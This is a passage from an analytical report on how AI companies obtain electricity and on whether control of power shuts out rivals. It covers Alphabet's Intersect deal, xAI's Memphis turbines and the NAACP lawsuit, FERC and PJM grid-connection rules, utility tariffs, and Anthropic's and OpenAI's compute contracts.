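Alphabet acquired Intersect's staff and "multiple gigawatts" of projects that Intersect was developing or building with Google, but did not give an exact figure. One of these projects is a data centre in Haskell County, Texas, with its own power plant next door. An analyst quoted in Energy Connects' *Alphabet to Buy Data Center Partner Intersect for $4.75 Billion* (2025) estimated that Intersect as a whole had about 7.5 GW of solar and storage in operation and another 8 GW in development.

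Alphabet's acquisition excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its Californian projects, which became an independent company backed by Intersect's earlier investors. It also excluded projects contracted to other customers, and the unfinished projects that Alphabet did acquire already had contracts with Google. No existing customer seems to have lost power.

When Alphabet bought Intersect, other buyers lost a possible future supplier. Intersect had spent 2025 marketing very large Texas sites to several hyperscalers, and the Milken Institute argues that the purchase turned a developer that would have served many buyers into one company's private supplier. The loss looks small compared with what other developers have planned. Projects totalling about 2,600 GW were waiting for a grid connection in the United States at the end of 2023. Only 14% of earlier projects reached operation.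 At that rate, about 364 GW would be built, and the whole 8 GW would equal about 2% of that. Fewer developers can deliver a power plant and a data centre site together, so the loss could be larger for a rival that needs both quickly.

### How xAI got power within months

The grid could supply only a fraction of the power that xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, needed to start. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes how xAI rented 16 MW turbines small enough to travel by truck, along with 34 truck-mounted gas engines. xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in four months. By the end of 2025 it had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centres.

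xAI began Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025 by buying a warehouse in Memphis. By 22 August the site had cooling equipment for about 200 MW, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry and published the article by Pandey and colleagues. The firm estimated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. The cooling equipment does not prove that the chips were running, but xAI had installed some of them by July.

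xAI rented its first turbines, so part of its early advantage came from a short lease rather than ownership. It later moved towards permanent plants. The Korean manufacturer Doosan booked a 1.9 GW turbine order to serve xAI, and in March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines totalling about 1.2 GW.

### The dispute over air permits

Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site. This let xAI deal with a different regulator. The Tennessee county that includes Memphis had approved 15 turbines for Colossus 1 only after months of argument with environmental groups. Mississippi let xAI run turbines without an air permit as long as it removed each one within 12 months, according to Scientific American.

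Under federal law, a gas plant of this kind generally needs a full review before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant in a year. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI installed 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without a permit, and that they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members nearby, wants the court to stop xAI from running the turbines without permits and to impose penalties.

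In July 2026, SpaceXAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines on the site (Nguyen, 2026: *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said this would take a year. In October, a judge denied the Trump administration's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

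On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the ruling makes xAI's approach riskier to copy, because a company could no longer rely on the exemption even if a state offered it.

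### What the power costs

Pandey and colleagues say that on-site power often costs much more than grid power. Neither xAI nor its suppliers appear to have published a price per megawatt-hour, but other figures allow a rough estimate.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for an off-grid data centre costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. With cooling, a site with 1 GW of IT power draws about 1.2 GW at full load, and uses about 7.4 million MWh a year if it runs at 70% of capacity. Repaying the $5 billion at 9% interest then costs about $74 per MWh over 20 years, or about $106 over ten.

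Fuel adds $34 to $41 per MWh at a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, since small turbines turn between a third and two fifths of the energy in gas into electricity. The total before maintenance is about $110 per MWh over 20 years or $145 over ten. This is two to three times the $50 used earlier for grid power, although that price leaves out network charges.

The difference is $440 million to $700 million a year for each gigawatt, or 5% to 8% of the data centre's total annual cost. On the earlier estimate, a year's delay would cost a developer with idle chips at least $5 billion. Getting power a year sooner would therefore cover the extra cost of the electricity for at least seven years.

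Holbrook and colleagues claim that a developer can earn back the cost of its power plant in 20 days. They assume annual revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt, which would require every chip to serve paying customers at today's best prices. At the $6.4 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic was earning at the start of 2026, recovering the cost would take about nine months, which is still quick for a power plant.

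### What ownership adds to a contract

The main benefit of owning a power plant is control over timing. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) reports that utilities have promised data centres 500 MW for 2027 and later postponed it to 2029, often without paying a penalty. A company that owns its plant can decide how much to spend on finishing sooner. Ownership can also remove a legal obstacle where a local utility has the exclusive right to sell electricity. An analyst quoted by Energy Connects said that a separate company supplying a Google data centre might infringe that right, while Google could supply itself.

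However, owning a power plant does not guarantee that it will be ready on time. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is a 2.45 GW plant for a data centre that OpenAI will use. The developer withdrew its application for gas turbines in April 2026, after more than 7,000 public comments, and switched to fuel cells. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline was due that same month, but its route had not been approved.

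An owner also has no power contract to renew, an advantage that smelters with their own dams had over those that depended on Bonneville. The advantage is greater for Intersect's solar farms than for SpaceXAI's gas turbines, because a gas plant's owner still has to negotiate with pipeline companies and fuel suppliers.

Secrecy is a smaller benefit of buying a developer. An independent developer that sells to several hyperscalers learns where each of them wants to build, whereas Intersect's staff work only for Alphabet after the purchase. But large sites are hard to hide, since air permits list the turbines, and SemiAnalysis counted the cooling units at Colossus 2 from pictures.

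### What it costs to own

Alphabet's $4.75 billion price for Intersect is less than a tenth of what 1 GW of Stargate would cost at its announced price, so a well-funded rival could afford a similar deal. Building the power plants costs far more than buying their developer, and the owner has to find that capital.

Gas plants are exposed to rising fuel prices. If the price of gas doubled, 1 GW of IT capacity would cost $250 million to $300 million more a year to power, or about 3% of the data centre's total cost. Solar farms avoid this risk, but their output varies with the weather.

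The most serious risk is that nobody will need the plant. A solar farm with a grid connection can sell its power to others if the data centre closes, but an off-grid gas plant has only one customer. Its owner could sell the turbines, but if demand for AI fell sharply, other companies would be selling theirs too. Turbine orders have collapsed before, soon after GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, and this is one reason the big manufacturers have been slow to expand.

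### Can rivals copy it?

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generation at AI data centres, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of the year. OpenAI was about to open an off-grid site in Texas with 1.4 GW of IT capacity, powered by more than 500 gas engines, and Anthropic and Meta have each signed deals for 300 to 500 MW of small engines. SemiAnalysis sells its order data to investors and suppliers, so it benefits from interest in this market, but it says it counts only firm orders. Most of this equipment is not yet running. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of 2026.

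Large gas turbines are the hardest equipment to get. In June 2026 the usual delivery time was three to four years, up from about 18 months. By September, the earliest factory slots were after 2030. Manufacturers take non-refundable payments to reserve later slots, and some buyers have reserved turbines without having a data centre for them.

Holders of these reservations have so far resold them, though early buyers could in principle use them to keep rivals out, as Alcoa might have done with dam sites. In one public resale, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% including all other costs. Even if a newcomer paid 46% more for an entire $5 billion plant, the extra $2.3 billion would be less than 5% of the cost of 1 GW of Stargate.

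A newcomer can also avoid large turbines. These were the main alternatives at the end of 2025, by Pandey and colleagues' estimates:

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Delivery time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines based on jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | Factories heavily booked |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Less efficient |
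| Gas engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Hundreds of units to service at a large site |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install once delivered | Cost, and parts that wear out in five to six years |

Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they emit much less nitrogen oxide and often get permits more easily. Solar panels with batteries burn no fuel, so they need no air permit for combustion, but nobody has run a very large data centre on them without the grid. The best working example, run by Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials in Nevada, has 12 MW of solar panels and uses the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. A solar farm averages roughly a quarter of its maximum output, so a steady 1 GW would need about 4 GW of panels and enough batteries to last through the night.

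As demand grew, the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders for data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that getting round the shortage of large turbines was far easier than many had feared.

Small units matter for the theory of exclusion because Rasmusen and colleagues showed that locking up suppliers works only if a newcomer needs some minimum scale. A company that needs 50 MW can buy a couple of dozen engines, and it may also have an easier time with regulators. At the emission rate that Holbrook and colleagues use as an example, a plant of up to about 259 MW stays under the 250-ton threshold, while a gigawatt plant would exceed it several times over. Some companies split a large site into several plants to stay below the threshold, but New Mexico's regulator initially objected that the limits proposed for Project Jupiter were too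 close to it.

Finance is a higher barrier for small companies. A lender wants a long contract with a reliable customer before it pays for a plant, the customer wants a credible completion date before signing, and the plant developer cannot offer that date until it has paid deposits on equipment. A hyperscaler can pay the deposits itself. Other companies can turn to suppliers such as VoltaGrid, which own the generators and sell the power under long contracts. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, got 328 MW of fuel cells this way under a ten-year agreement. An AI developer without a strong credit record or a wealthy backer would probably have to rent space from a company like Nebius.

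### Is power really the limit?

One argument that electricity need not hold back AI in the United States is that new supply could cover AI's growing demand. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, estimated that demand at about 5 GW and forecast that it could pass 50 GW by 2030, which would be just over 5% of the country's generating capacity, according to S&P Global. Demand would grow by about 9 GW a year, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain about 15 GW of dependable capacity annually, rising to more than 20 GW by 2030. Other users will need some of that, but the 75 GW of on-site equipment already on order would more than cover the increase in AI's demand if suppliers delivered it all. Developers can also afford on-site power because electricity is a small part of their costs.

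The strongest reply is that new grid power will take years to arrive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the US grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027, and that the country will add less than 10 GW of gas generation a year until 2028. Transformers and turbines both take three to four years to arrive. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, accordingly treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity.

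The two sides also disagree about demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to add 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030, many times the growth implied by the joint report. If they are right, the grid will fall far short, and on-site plants will have to power more than half of new data centres from 2028, which they think is possible. Their forecast therefore supports the view that companies can spend their way out of the shortage, at least if they can afford $5 billion per gigawatt. Over the next two or three years, the shortage will probably determine whose data centres open first, which favours companies that ordered equipment early. It is much less likely to shut out a well-funded rival for a decade.

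### Outbidding a utility, and selling surplus power

Technology companies also compete with utilities for power plants. Amazon bought Sunstone, the largest solar project planned in Oregon, at a bankruptcy auction. The Milken Institute reports that Amazon also outbid Puget Sound Energy, a regulated utility in Washington State, for a solar plant. About half of the utility's customers have low incomes.

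This is evidence of harm to households more than to other AI developers. The utility has to find power elsewhere, and its customers pay more if that power is more expensive. A rival AI developer would be harmed only if it had wanted the same plant or had to buy power from the same regional market.

In most of the United States, a company that wants to sell surplus power wholesale at market prices needs FERC's permission. FERC gave that permission to a Google subsidiary in 2010, and Meta applied for it in 2025. The permission makes it less risky to buy power early, because the company can sell the power if a data centre opens late. It also gives the company a reason not to hoard power, as resale rights did for the smelters. It could help a company profit from high prices, but it does not by itself keep a rival from buying power.

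### Proposals to bar technology companies from owning energy companies

The AI Now Institute wants Congress and federal regulators to consider structural separation, which means barring a company from owning several stages of a supply chain. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possible versions, including a ban on large technology companies owning energy companies and data centres. The institute's *Corporate Power* also calls for antitrust limits on acquisitions of important energy infrastructure.

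In the 1990s, FERC set a precedent by requiring utilities that owned both power plants and transmission lines to open their lines to competing generators. Nobody could easily duplicate those lines, so a utility could use them to favour its own plants. Neither Alphabet nor SpaceXAI controls anything comparable, since rivals can hire other developers and buy other generators, although they may have to wait.

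A ban on owning energy companies would have stopped the Intersect purchase, but not Google's October 2026 agreements to buy power from Constellation. Such a ban could therefore push companies from building new plants towards buying the output of existing ones, which is worse for other buyers. A narrower rule could restrict purchases of existing plants and leave companies free to build new ones. Regulators reviewing the merger could also have required Intersect to keep offering sites to other customers. When the Milken Institute wrote about the deal, no federal agency had challenged a technology company's move into energy.

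## Who gets connected to the grid: the PJM rules for data centres

A company with its own generators can start operating a data centre before the grid is ready, but most data centres still need a grid connection. In PJM, several bodies together decide who gets connected, how soon, and who pays for the new lines. FERC regulates transmission and wholesale sales, the states regulate sales to final customers, and PJM plans a network that local utilities own. During 2026 these bodies argued over almost every rule for data centres. Smaller AI companies are most at risk from rules that let large buyers negotiate special terms and rules that require large payments before a project earns anything.

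### Amazon, Talen and the Susquehanna plant

In March 2024 Amazon paid the power company Talen $650 million for a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW of the plant's output. The data centre was to draw power directly from the plant, without it passing the meter where the plant joins the grid, so Amazon would avoid most transmission charges. PJM had already agreed to 300 MW of co-located demand, and in June 2024 it asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW.

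Two utility groups, American Electric Power (AEP) and Exelon, objected that the data centre would still depend on the grid to keep its supply stable. They estimated that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year in transmission costs that Amazon had avoided. FERC refused the request two to one in November 2024. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this agreement needed terms that its standard contract lacked. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, arguing that the refusal was bad for reliability and national security.

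Despite FERC's refusal, Amazon signed a new contract with Talen in June 2025 for up to 1,920 MW until 2042, twice the original amount. Talen was to deliver this power over the public grid, so Amazon would pay for transmission. The contract covers about three quarters of the plant's roughly 2,500 MW capacity, and all of it is existing output. FERC's refusal therefore changed who paid for the lines, but the new contract still left other buyers with less of the plant's output than before.

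### Standard terms for co-location

FERC had ruled on one contract and left the general question open. In February 2025 it ordered PJM and its transmission owners to justify their co-location rules or propose better ones. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) followed in December and required new ones. Until then each transmission owner had treated co-location in its own way, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Standby or Stand Firm*, a think tank's guide to the ruling. A customer can now choose among four kinds of service:

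| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Full network service | PJM plans the grid to serve the whole data centre, and the customer pays on its whole demand, including what the neighbouring plant supplies |
| Interim service | Grid power that PJM can interrupt, until the upgrades for full service are finished |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of dependable grid power, which the customer agrees not to exceed |
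| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power only when the network has room |

The interim service could save the most time. The law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, explains that a large data centre that wants full service would probably have to wait for every necessary network upgrade, but it can now start earlier if it accepts interruptions until then.

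FERC also protected other buyers from deals like the first Susquehanna contract. An existing plant cannot withdraw capacity from the grid to serve a co-located customer until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner must pay for them (JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*). In June 2026 FERC set the rates and terms for the new services but rejected parts of PJM's proposed wording (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026).

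Published terms should help smaller companies, which can pick from a list instead of negotiating an exception and defending it before FERC. They would still have to find a plant with spare output and land beside it, which the hyperscalers have been looking for longer.

### The June orders

Most data centres do not sit beside a power plant. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads of every kind. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with six orders telling regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules. According to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026), FERC thought PJM could not manage the expected growth through ad hoc arrangements.

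The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that:

- has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site;
- connects at more than 69 kilovolts;
- is not co-located with a generator.

FERC found that PJM's existing rules appeared unreasonable because they lacked a clear process for applying and for studying each request. They also lacked a standard agreement for recovering the cost of network upgrades, and a service for customers willing to cut their use at busy times. PJM had 60 days to answer. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators failed to fix the problems, calling this "a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Consumer advocates from five states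 complained that the order did not settle who would pay for upgrades to the wider network (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

FERC also said it did not want to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, and asked for time to finish agreements that were nearly complete. That is fair to companies that have spent money relying on a contract. But if the new terms are stricter, the companies that signed early will keep the easier ones, and most of the largest early customers are hyperscalers or their landlords.

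### PJM's plan to cut new data centres first

PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that growth. PJM has no clear power to turn them away. In March 2026 FERC dismissed a complaint from PJM's market monitor, which had tried to establish that PJM could reject large loads. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reports that FERC found the complaint inadequate but called the issues it raised very important.

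On 13 August PJM proposed to connect new data centres and decide in advance which customers would lose power first. Under PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), a large load could connect without bringing any new generation, but would have to cut its use or switch to backup equipment in a shortage. The plan would have worked as follows:

1. PJM would compare the customer's demand with the new capacity it had built or contracted for, plus any credit from PJM's own emergency purchase of capacity.
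2. Any uncovered demand would go on an interim service.
3. In a shortage, PJM would call for cuts in this uncovered demand before calling on existing customers who are paid to reduce their use.
4. PJM would divide the cuts among utility areas, and the states and local distributors would decide how to apply them to individual customers (Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation*).

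A 500 MW data centre that has contracted for 300 MW from a new plant would have 200 MW uncovered. If shortages lasted 50 hours a year and the company had no backup, it would lose about $7 million of revenue a year, at the $6.4 billion per gigawatt that Anthropic was earning at the start of 2026. Covering the 200 MW with new capacity at $555 per megawatt-day, the price limit in PJM's emergency purchase, would cost about $41 million a year, less any saving on ordinary capacity charges. A company without much capital might well have preferred the interruptions, especially for training, which it can pause and resume. Interruptions are a bigger problem for a company serving customers around the clock.

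The cuts would have fallen only on new data centres, putting newcomers at a disadvantage. A company that had connected a few years earlier would have kept the same priority as households.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, holding that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States regulate retail service, and the plan evidently exceeded PJM's authority even though it let states choose which customers to cut. As for discrimination, the plan could have treated two identical data centres on the same street differently because one had arrived later or brought no supply. FERC kept two small pieces of the plan (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026, *Strike Two*). Changes to how PJM tracks very large users will go ahead (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago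 electricity customers*).

For now, the ruling means new data centres do not automatically lose power first. This helps them but leaves existing customers, including households, with more of the risk.

PJM and the other grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November, about three months after the original deadline. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study could cut costs, because a data centre near a new plant may need fewer new lines. It would also give every applicant a date to plan around, which matters most to a company that cannot afford to keep several sites waiting. FERC still has to rule on the proposal.

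### An emergency purchase that shrank

PJM normally secures generation through annual capacity auctions. When these fell short of its reserve target, it planned a separate emergency purchase from new supply, called the reliability backstop, and later moved it from 2027 to September 2026. Paula Conboy, who chairs PJM's board, said waiting would pose a heightened risk to reliability (Acharya (2026), in *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*). The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, put the shortfall at 6,831 MW and the maximum contract length at 15 years. At the price limit of $555 per MW-day, 6,800 MW would cost up to $1.4 billion a year.

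FERC approved only part of the plan because it was concerned about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase. By early November the target had fallen sharply. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

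The target is the gap between the capacity PJM expects to need and the capacity it expects to have, so a modest change in the forecast can remove most of it. The fall of about 91% therefore does not show that forecast demand was overstated by the same proportion. The 6,170 MW reduction equals about a fifth of the 30 GW of data centre growth that PJM had predicted. PJM had also planned to lower the target to account for signed contracts for new supply and large sites that agreed to cut their use.

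Forecasts become inflated partly because a developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and then build at whichever site is ready first, and each utility may count the request. According to FERC's June order, the Chicago utility ComEd told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier. AES Ohio expected enough new load by 2032 to nearly triple its peak demand. In an April analysis, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that only a third of 240 GW of planned data centre construction was under way, though some of the rest may be scheduled for later.

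The lower forecasts may be biased too. Under PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), each area's share of the cost would depend on its forecast growth and stay fixed for 15 years, so a utility that expected this had a good reason to forecast low. If the new forecasts are too low, PJM will buy too little and power will be scarcer when the data centres arrive. Customers would have paid for plants that nobody needed if the earlier forecasts were too high. Exaggerated forecasts also make small AI companies wait longer, because utilities have to study projects that will never be built.

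### What utilities ask of large customers

Utilities have their own way of finding out which requests are serious, which is to make customers pay for capacity whether they use it or not. AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of AEP that owns lines but not power plants, stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in 2023 because it lacked the transmission capacity to serve them. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved a special tariff for new data centres above 25 MW. They must:

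- pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less;
- commit for 12 years, including up to four years in which to build up their demand;
- prove that they can meet these obligations;
- pay an exit fee if they cancel the project or cannot keep to the contract.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio's pending data centre requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. More than half of the earlier total had apparently come from developers unwilling to commit money. Some of the remaining requests may also be speculative, but their developers now have money at stake.

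The hyperscalers opposed AEP Ohio's proposal and argued for less strict terms. This counts against the idea that they welcome such tariffs as a way to keep out smaller firms, although they may still benefit from the tariffs.

### The guarantee for a 500 MW site

The size of the guarantee depends on the utility's charges and rules, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a customer reserves 500 MW, the utility charges $8 per kilowatt a month for the use of its lines, and the minimum payment is 85%. The customer then owes at least

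500,000 kW × 85% × $8 × 12 = $40.8 million a year,

or about $490 million over 12 years, ignoring the build-up period. If the utility wants security for half of this, the guarantee is $245 million. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments would be about $122 million.

Large-load tariffs often exempt customers with high credit ratings from posting security, or allow a parent company's guarantee instead. A start-up with no rating would need to deposit cash or get a bank guarantee, for which the bank would probably want cash too.

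| | Hyperscaler with a high credit rating | Start-up with no rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments | $40.8 million a year | $40.8 million a year |
| Security | None, or a parent's promise | $245 million |
| Annual cost of the security | Almost nothing | About $15 million |
| Security as a share of a $25 billion site | – | 1% |

The annual cost assumes that the start-up pays 10% for its capital and earns 4% on the deposit. The site's cost is based on Stargate's announced price. A company able to fill 500 MW with chips could raise another 1% of the site's cost for the guarantee, but the start-up has to post the money years before the site earns anything. The $245 million would be a quarter of the funds of a company that had raised $1 billion. The burden would be greater for a landlord that provides only the building and power equipment, because the security would be about 3% of its investment.

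The burden is also smaller for smaller sites. A 50 MW data centre would need $24.5 million on the same terms, and one below AEP Ohio's 25 MW threshold would be exempt. A speculator who made five requests for 500 MW each would tie up $1.2 billion, so the tariff is much harder on speculators than on a small company with one real project.

### The companies' pledge to pay their own way

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to "build, bring or buy" the power for their data centres, pay for the grid upgrades the centres need, and negotiate separate rates with utilities and states. The pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, according to the technology news site TechInformed. A company might read "buy" to include power from plants that already run, as in Meta's contract for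 the Clinton plant and about three quarters of Google's October purchase from Constellation.

The best argument for such promises is that they could limit household bills. PJM's capacity price for 2026–27 rose to $329 per megawatt-day, more than 11 times the rate two years earlier. The market monitor attributed about $7.4 billion (45%) of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres. If data centres brought enough new capacity to cover their own demand, other customers would avoid much of that cost. AI developers can afford such prices far more easily than households can. At the 2026–27 price, capacity for a 1 GW data centre costs $120 million a year, a little over 1% of its total annual cost.

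The objection is that only rich companies can bring their own power. David Sherman of io.net, which sells computing spread across many smaller machines, warned in TechInformed of "a two-tier tech economy". Sherman has a commercial interest in the argument, but capital is a real obstacle. A 15-year contract for 500 MW of new capacity at PJM's $555 limit would commit the buyer to paying $1.5 billion, and the plant's developer would have to persuade its lenders that a start-up could pay that much.

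The rule's effect depends on who signs the contracts. Few start-ups connect 500 MW themselves. Most rent computing from a cloud owner, which spreads the cost across many customers, so the rule would raise their rent slightly but not stop them from starting. It would burden an independent developer or specialist AI cloud more if it wanted its own site.

A pledge by seven companies cannot directly exclude anyone, but regulators could impose the same promise on everyone. PJM's August plan came close to this. The American Public Power Association described it as a way to connect large customers that brought their own supplies, in line with the pledge. The plan would have covered every new large load in most of PJM, but it offered an interruptible alternative. A rule that required new generation without an alternative would be a much stronger barrier, though it would also help households more.

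PJM's fast track for new power plants more clearly favours large projects. FERC approved it in June 2026 for projects of at least 250 MW that can start within three years, with up to ten requests a year for two years (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). The threshold makes sense if the aim is to add the most capacity with the fewest studies, but a company that needed 50 MW of new supply could use the track only by sharing a plant with other buyers.

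### Connections that nobody uses

Minimum payments discourage speculators, but they are too small to rule out a wealthy company holding capacity to keep it from rivals. Under the illustrative tariff, leaving 500 MW idle would cost $40.8 million a year, while a year's delay to a site of that size would cost a rival whose chips were ready at least $2.5 billion. No public evidence shows a hyperscaler reserving connections for this purpose, and an empty site would also delay the company's own growth.

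Some rules try to limit duplicate requests when customers apply. A Texas law of June 2025 requires customers of 75 MW or more to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that might lead them to drop this one. PJM's planned registry of large loads should also make duplicates easier to spot.

Other rules let grid operators take back capacity later, as French operators can when a site does not grow as planned. Since 2018 FERC has required grid operators to let a new power plant use the spare part of an older plant's connection, but it has no equivalent rule for data centres. Taking capacity back would free connections for newcomers, but it could also penalise the wrong company. A start-up whose funding arrives six months late may lose its place, while a hyperscaler can keep its capacity by filling the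 site with ordinary cloud servers until its AI chips arrive.

Letting companies transfer unused capacity would be gentler. Kaiser had a reason to give up its Bonneville power when it could resell it, and a company with an idle 500 MW connection would have a similar incentive. But the seller would keep the profit, which would give speculators a new reason to join the queue unless the utility capped the resale price or kept part of the gain.

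## AI developers that rent their power: Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller laboratories

Most AI developers never apply for a grid connection, because they rent computing from a company that already has one. Anthropic and OpenAI both reached the frontier this way, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI ranked first and Anthropic third in Epoch AI's estimates of compute in use. This is the best evidence against the idea that control of energy shuts developers out. The evidence is weaker for smaller laboratories, which have neither Anthropic's revenue nor the backing of its suppliers.

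### Who supplies Anthropic and OpenAI

American companies must file an S-1 registration statement before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, and the company amended it a week later to add third-quarter figures. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

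These are some of the largest supply agreements of the two companies, at the size announced or reported when they signed:

| Developer | Supplier | Capacity | Price and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Over $100 billion across ten years |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW, from 2027 | – |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Up to 1 GW | $30 billion |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Two groups of data centres | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
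| OpenAI | Oracle | 4.5 GW | Reportedly $300 billion over about five years |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | – | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 2 GW | $100 billion over eight years |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | – | Up to $22.4 billion |

Anthropic expected to have nearly 1 GW of the Amazon capacity by the end of 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts" of Google's chips, so the 3.5 GW figure is an estimate from DataCenterNews US's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal with Google, Broadcom* (2026). The amount has probably grown. Broadcom, which helps to design the chips, indicated in September that Anthropic would need 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). The SpaceX total comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) and covers deals signed between May and October 2026.

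By October 2026 Anthropic had contracts for 15 GW, more than ten times what it had at the end of 2025. The contracted total is nearly as much as the IT power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the planned capacity as 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW to particular sites. The remaining 5.4 to 9.1 GW had no known site and may still need land and electricity.

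OpenAI also buys from several suppliers, and its largest contracts by price are with Oracle and Microsoft. In April 2026 it told investors that its computing capacity was an advantage over Anthropic, and it called Anthropic's failure to buy enough a "strategic misstep" (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Within days Anthropic had signed for the 5 GW from Amazon. GeekWire noted that Amazon had struck a similar deal with OpenAI two months earlier and invested $50 billion in the company.

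### Paying extra at short notice

Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, and that it has underestimated its own needs. It fills the gap with short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Short-term contracts came to $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

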